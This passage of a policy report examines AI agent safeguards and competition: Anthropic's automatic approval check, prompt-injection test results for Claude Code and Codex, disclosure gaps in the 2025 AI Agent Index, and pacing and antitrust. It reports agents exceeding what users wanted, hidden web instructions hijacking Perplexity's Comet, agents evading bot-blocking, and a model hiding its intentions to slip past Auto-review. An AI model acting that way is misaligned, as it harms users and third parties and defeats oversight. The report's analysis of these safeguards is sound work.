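The first stage is deliberately set to flag actions readily, and the second rechecks whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic chose to let a larger number of dangerous actions through in return for far fewer interruptions. That makes the product more pleasant to use, and may also make it safer in practice if people would switch off a check that blocked 850 harmless actions.

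The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own settings, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The figures also rely on a model's grading of the harm.

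Competition can most easily spread safeguards that, like automatic approval, let customers do more. Anthropic says that business customers who use automatic approval complete about 25% more code changes, although the customers keenest to use it may have been more productive anyway.

### Prompt-injection scores

Anthropic also paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to try the same attacks on Claude Code and Codex. Trajectory Labs made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a data leak or financial fraud.

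| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with the automatic check | 0 of 720 |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

Claude's advantage came almost entirely from the models, which resisted nearly every attack even with the checks off. Auto-review helped Codex more, stopping about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

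The comparison has several weaknesses besides who paid for it. The testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic never saw these scenarios, but it may have trained its newer models to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7. The testers also used their own browser connection for both products, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. By the time Anthropic published the results in August, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review.

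Zero successes in 720 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But ten attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, and counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 4%.

Auto-review did better in OpenAI's own test. In April, Trębacz and colleagues reported that it denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases across three kinds of attack, including password theft. The rate fell to 90.2% when they included deletions and data tampering, though they judged most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. They didn't publish the number of cases, and they tested the reviewer alone, whereas Trajectory Labs tested the reviewer and the agent together.

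Codex's 5.83% may not be better than the success rate of about half that Bengio and colleagues charted, because theirs allowed ten attempts and Codex's counts each attempt separately. The 42 successes in the Codex test could have come from as few as 5 of the 72 scenarios or as many as 42, so the share that succeeded at least once in ten attempts could be anywhere from 7% to 58%.

Buyers can't place Copilot Cowork on any of these scales because its card gives no test results, although Microsoft says its tests cover hidden instructions and unauthorised actions. To compare two office agents, a buyer would need results from the same attacks, with the same number of attempts, on the complete products with the settings its staff will use.

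### Thirty agents and 240 entries

Missing results are common across the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents. The researchers used what companies had made public by the end of 2025, along with corrections from the companies, and didn't test the agents themselves.

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, for a total of 240 safety entries across 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. The missing share was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

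Only ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards that covered the agent and not just the underlying model. (A case study in the same paper counts two such agents, not four.) Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, with the main exceptions in China, so several products with quite different permissions can share one model's system card.

An undisclosed safeguard may still exist. The researchers recorded "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something was absent. They asked every company for corrections, but only four sent substantial comments. Enterprise vendors may also show test results to customers privately. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging", but that judgment is therefore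 about what the public can check.

The 2025 AI Agent Index also predates Claude Cowork, Copilot Cowork and ChatGPT Work, and the project's website still showed that edition in June 2026.

### Who answers for a mistake

If Copilot Cowork emails a confidential file to the wrong person, at least four parties may have contributed. Anthropic trained the model, Microsoft built the approval prompt and the filters, an administrator at the customer's company gave the employee access, and the employee approved the email.

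Microsoft describes Anthropic as a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft tells customers to make sure employees know they are responsible for reviewing and approving the agent's actions. Anthropic tells users of its own product, "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude". Both companies thus put responsibility on the person reading the approval prompt, and in Anthropic's experiment such people caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Employees may do better with an email preview, which is easier to understand than a command.

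These are instructions for using a product, and a contract or a court could divide the cost of a failure differently. The cause of a failure could also be hard to find. Microsoft's card names two Claude models, but Microsoft also lets customers run Copilot Cowork on GPT 5.5. A customer who chooses GPT 5.5 can't tell from the card whether Microsoft ran the same tests on it.

HubSpot, which sells software for managing customers, has a similar arrangement. Its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, and it supplies templates that customers fill in, choosing which tools the agents can use. By default an agent needs approval to act, but a customer can set it to start whenever a record changes and to act without approval. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of HubSpot and its customer. Customers can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee every way they will use the agents.

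In 2025, security researchers found that instructions hidden in a web page could take control of Perplexity's Comet browser, and that a specially written link could extract data from services connected to it. Once given a task, Comet carried on without asking for approval, whereas ChatGPT agent stopped for approval before steps such as paying. A model developer can train a model to resist hidden instructions, but Perplexity decides whether Comet asks before acting. The researchers reported vulnerabilities rather than actual losses, so the case doesn't show who would have to compensate a customer for a loss.

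### What buyers pay for

Anthropic paid for a comparison with Codex and used it to promote Claude Code, so it evidently thinks some buyers care about prompt injection. The similarity of the two products made the comparison possible, as supporters of competition would expect.

The customers Anthropic quotes want fewer interruptions as well as safety. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automatic check because tiresome prompts were driving engineers to bypass permissions altogether. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai says his colleagues hated the prompts, but his company considered skipping them too dangerous. He now uses the automatic check for all the code he writes, and returns to manual approval for some work that affects other teams. Anthropic chose these customers, so their accounts can't show what buyers in general want.

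Kai's account also suggests that the people who use an agent and the company that pays for it want different things. An engineer saves time by skipping a prompt, but the company bears most of the harm if a database is lost. Firms competing for individual subscribers could therefore weaken prompts that firms competing for corporate contracts would keep. The stricter Enterprise defaults fit this explanation.

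It is less clear that customers will pay extra for safety. Anthropic used to charge Claude Code subscribers for the computing power the automatic check used, but stopped when it made the check the default. It may have worried that the charge would put people off, or just wanted a default without a surcharge. Microsoft does charge for its agent-management tools, but a price list doesn't show how many customers buy them or why.

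Corporate buyers may be satisfied with compliance certificates, even though these don't show how often an agent follows a hidden instruction. Only five of the 30 agents in the Index had no documented compliance standards, such as SOC 2, under which an outside auditor examines how a company protects customers' data. Ten had no documented safety framework. Enterprise agents also had the largest share of missing safety information, although their buyers should be the best able to demand it.

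Stronger evidence would come from purchasing rules that set a maximum injection rate, from insurers that charge less for agents with particular safeguards, or from contract renewals before and after a breach. Renewals would be especially useful because they show what customers do when leaving is expensive. Researchers could also use them to test the assumption in Tsoy's model that accidents cost the seller money.

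### Protection for strangers

A website owner may want to know when an agent is visiting, but the owner isn't the agent's customer. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven of the 30 agents had published stable identifiers that a website could check, while six made their traffic look like it came from an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests so that websites could verify their source.

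The maker of the agent Browser Use advertised that its product could get past systems designed to block bots and browse "like a human". This resembles the lenient garages, because the customer gains from a product that evades a control protecting someone else. Agents may also pass for ordinary users without their makers intending it as a selling point. When Claude uses the browser built into its desktop app, website owners see what looks like ordinary traffic from the user's device, but that may be only because the browser runs there.

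Approval systems leave a similar gap for severe harms, not just minor ones such as unwelcome visits to a website. Auto-review is designed to allow some risky actions when the user explicitly asks for them, and a permission prompt can't stop a user who wants to cause damage. Protection against deliberate misuse therefore depends mainly on the model's refusals and the developer's filters and monitoring.

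These systems also offer little protection against loss of control. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check it.

Prompt-injection defences do more to protect outsiders. A company may demand them to protect its own files, but they also make it harder for an attacker to use agents at thousands of companies against others.

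## Whether rivals can slow down together

Protection against severe harms depends heavily on what AI developers choose to do, but a developer that withholds a dangerous model may fall behind its rivals. If all of them held back together, none would fall behind. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted something like this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up.

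### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh asked whether firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government making them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

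No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger, because the capability already exists. The danger ends only when the threshold rises to that firm's level of capability.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Suppose that α is 40% a year and β is 20%, that safety research moves at half of full speed, and that firms discount future profits at 30% a year. Both firms start level with the threshold. With these invented numbers, the paper's formulas give the value of a firm's future profits, in multiples of its current annual profit:

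| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Both race | Both keep to the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Race |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5.0 | Race or pace |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5.0 | Pace |

The boundaries between these outcomes lie at hazards of 10% and 20%. A firm that keeps to the threshold gives up half its speed, which costs it 20 percentage points of profit growth a year. If its rival slows too, the firm gets 10 points back, so the net cost is 10 points, or (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below 10%, both firms earn more by racing, and neither would keep to a slowdown. People outside the firms might still badly want one, since the firms count only their own lost profits.

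The upper boundary, (1 − g)α, is what a leader loses by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. Above 20%, even that leader gains by slowing for a while, so the racing can't be permanent.

Between the boundaries, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows until the rival catches up, its future profits are worth 0.3396 times its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep it racing, although two level firms that paced together would each get 0.40. An agreement, or a good reason to trust the other firm, could therefore be worth a lot.

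Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the research moved at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 5% and 10%. But if pacing starts when capability is already far above the threshold, the leader does better to keep racing than to wait through a long pause that is still dangerous.

The model covers only severe harm, and it assumes that there are only two firms and that both know exactly where the safety threshold is. There are more than two AI developers, and Anthropic's trouble telling whether its own models had crossed a danger threshold suggests that developers would argue about where the safety threshold is.

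### What a rival can't see

Developers can study each other's released models but know much less about the ones still in the laboratory. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between developing a capability and releasing it. Each firm threatens to race if the other speeds up, but a firm that speeds up secretly can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the example, a one-year delay lets it gain the equivalent of six months' work at full speed. The rival can't close that gap, because both firms then race at the same speed.

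If the hazard is 11% a year, just above the lower boundary, keeping to the threshold is still worth 5. Cheating is worth 4.88 if the rival finds out after three months and 5.21 if it takes a year, so cheating is the better choice only if detection takes longer than about six months. At a hazard of 15%, this break-even delay rises to about three years, because racing puts the cheating firm's own profits at greater risk. Pacing fails below 10%, however short the delay. Above 20%, the firms can sustain it however long detection takes, though they could also end up racing.

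Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay. That would work only if rivals learned what the evaluator saw. An evaluator who reports to the company's own managers may improve safety there, but competitors would know no more than before.

*Racing to the Precipice* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, because more information usually raises the risk of disaster in its model. But its teams choose their precautions only once, so the others can't respond when a team with a small lead cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so each can respond if the other speeds up.

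The second model fits better because developers release new AI systems every few months and can react to one another. The first might fit better near the end of a race, if one last advance could decide it. An evaluator could reduce both problems by confirming that a firm was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing how close its rivals were.

### From joint tests to the White House

The first joint efforts were about sharing information and testing. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how it works. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which each tested the other's models. Felstead writes that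 such exchanges can reveal dangers that a company's own tests miss.

Developers also cooperate when they have a commercial reason to. In April 2026, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese competitors from replicating their technology.

Employees have also called publicly for a way to slow AI development. According to Fudenberg and Koh, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace development. The statement refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Because people chose whether to sign, the statement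 can't show how common this view is, but the signers were in a position to know about the pressure.

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes as proposing three escalating steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, to their systems, training and safety practices. They would then coordinate their pace, and finally countries would cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised that "we will do the same", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). His post didn't include a date or name an evaluator.

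Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, didn't endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong reason to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This repeats the argument for competition, which is weakest when a product endangers people other than its customers.

Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The other signers came from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI), according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats,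 and models that break into other systems. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

| Attempt | What it commits companies to | Who checks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests, August 2025 | Nothing after the pilot | Each company tested the other's models | In September 2026 OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks |
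| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary sharing of information | No public details | A fund for independent safety research |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing, since employees signed it and companies didn't | Nobody | Amodei's essay in September |
| Pledges by Amodei and Altman, 12 September 2026 | Access for outside evaluators | The evaluators | OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, though two outside groups hadn't verified its repairs |
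| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Controls and audits, with no limit on speed | An outside auditor and a board committee at each company | Deadlines agreed on 3 December |

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet, also by 31 January.

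The Accord has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so passing an audit at one company may not mean the same as passing at another. The auditors report to each company's own board committee, and unless their findings reach competitors, the audits won't shorten the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could make the audits easier to compare.

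On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline would fall around the start of February 2027.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bars rivals from agreeing to restrain trade, for example by limiting what they produce. To trust each other enough to pace development together, developers need to know about each other's unreleased models and plans, but exchanging that information could itself bring legal trouble.

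Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, separates the safer exchanges from the riskier ones:

| What rivals share or agree on | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Signs of an attack, flaws in models, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques | Usually acceptable if they leave out commercial plans |
| Joint safety tests | Existing law can allow them when they are reasonably necessary for safety |
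| Technical standards and conditions for releasing a model | Closer to the line, because they can affect product design |
| Capabilities, spending on training and release dates | Closer to the line, because they reveal or shape competitive plans |
| A joint slowdown | The greatest concern, because it can limit output and innovation |

Irregular shared the kind of information in the first row when it warned OpenAI about the open internet connection that Anthropic had found in its tests. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for US competition law, said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Their statement didn't cover agreements on the pace of development.

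Lawyers disagree about whether a good purpose would protect such an agreement. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at the reason given for it. He thinks the companies should have proposed writing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law already protects agreements for that purpose.

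A safety agreement can also make products worse. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers could do something similar by agreeing on a minimum standard and promising each other not to exceed it.

### A lawsuit and a request for an exemption

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the essay and the public replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted the same day. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own and object only to "collective restraint".

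The subscribers may find it hard to prove that they lost anything. In another case, described in Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), consumers claimed that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search. A federal judge dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that they would have had better search options without the agreements.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm watches the other and decides for itself, without signing an agreement. That is closer to the conduct that the plaintiffs accept. But if executives announce on the same day that they all want to slow down, a plaintiff could call that an agreement.

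Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Altman meant evaluators and safety tests while Amodei also had in mind talks about the pace of AI development.

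Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both regulation and an exemption from competition law (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open, saying on 17 September that he would meet any developer with a concern but that none had asked (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a joint slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

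Companies also lack up-to-date official guidance. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. It was still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

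### Rules that reach every rival

A law can require the same precaution of every competitor, and companies can obey it without agreeing among themselves. In the earlier example, two firms were deciding whether to test for another month. When a failure would cost a firm 400, each gained 10 by shipping immediately, so both shipped and earned 30 each. A fine of more than 10 for skipping the tests would make both firms test and earn 50 each. If the regulator caught only one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed 40.

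In Gan's model of three labs, too, a common rule reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than one lab's restraint did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the need for enforcement depends on the hazard. At 15% a year, both firms prefer pacing and may only need assurance that the other will do the same. At 5%, both prefer to race, so a government that wanted to protect outsiders would have to make them slow down.

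Existing laws don't go that far. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report to the authorities. Felstead points out that such duties can raise safety standards at every company at once. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Illinois SB 315 also targets frontier developers. The European and New York rules cover testing and disclosure, so a developer can comply without slowing down.

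These rules could still help with pacing. If developers had to report on models before release, a regulator could spot a sudden acceleration sooner than competitors could. It could also review sensitive plans without the companies having to show them to each other. But a state or the EU has little power over a developer that does no business there. Amodei's third step, cooperation between countries, would have to fill that gap.

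### Whether slowing protects the leaders

Ferguson suspects that AI companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel.

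A safety rule could protect large companies from smaller rivals even if nobody intended it to. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% at one that earns $50 million. Companies that help to set the standard can also choose tests that suit their own models.

Lawmakers can reduce the first problem by applying the most expensive duties only to the largest developers or the most capable models. The second is harder to avoid because the companies with the most advanced models also know the most about testing them, so independent experts and smaller competitors would need a say in the standards.

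Slowing down doesn't always favour the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits at the threshold while the follower works at full speed and catches up. A rule that stopped everyone at the same level of capability would similarly let followers catch up. A rule that halved every developer's speed would preserve the existing order for longer, so Ferguson's objection applies more strongly to it.

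The critics have interests too, since Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez criticised. A company can also profit from a rule that reduces a real danger, so we can't judge whether pacing is necessary from the fact that Anthropic might benefit from it. But that possible benefit is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the rules and check compliance.

### Software firms outside the measures

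None of these measures is aimed at a software firm that builds its agents entirely on another company's model. The Accord covers companies "training and deploying frontier models", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but its agreement covers only information sharing. The embedded evaluators would work inside frontier developers, and the EU duties described above fall on whoever provides the model.

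A firm such as HubSpot would still benefit if OpenAI had to make its models safer. But no embedded evaluator or auditor under the Accord would check the tools and approval settings that HubSpot and its customers choose. Ordinary law still applies to those choices. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, argues that existing law covers "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and has no exemption for AI.

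Slowing model development also wouldn't stop firms from competing over office agents, because they can keep adding features to products that run on existing models. OpenAI launched Dots while it had paused the training of its most capable models. If every leading model stayed the same for six months, sellers would have to compete on other things, such as price, connectors or how much an agent may do without asking. A pause meant to prevent severe harms could therefore increase the pressure to weaken permission prompts and other safeguards against ordinary product failures.
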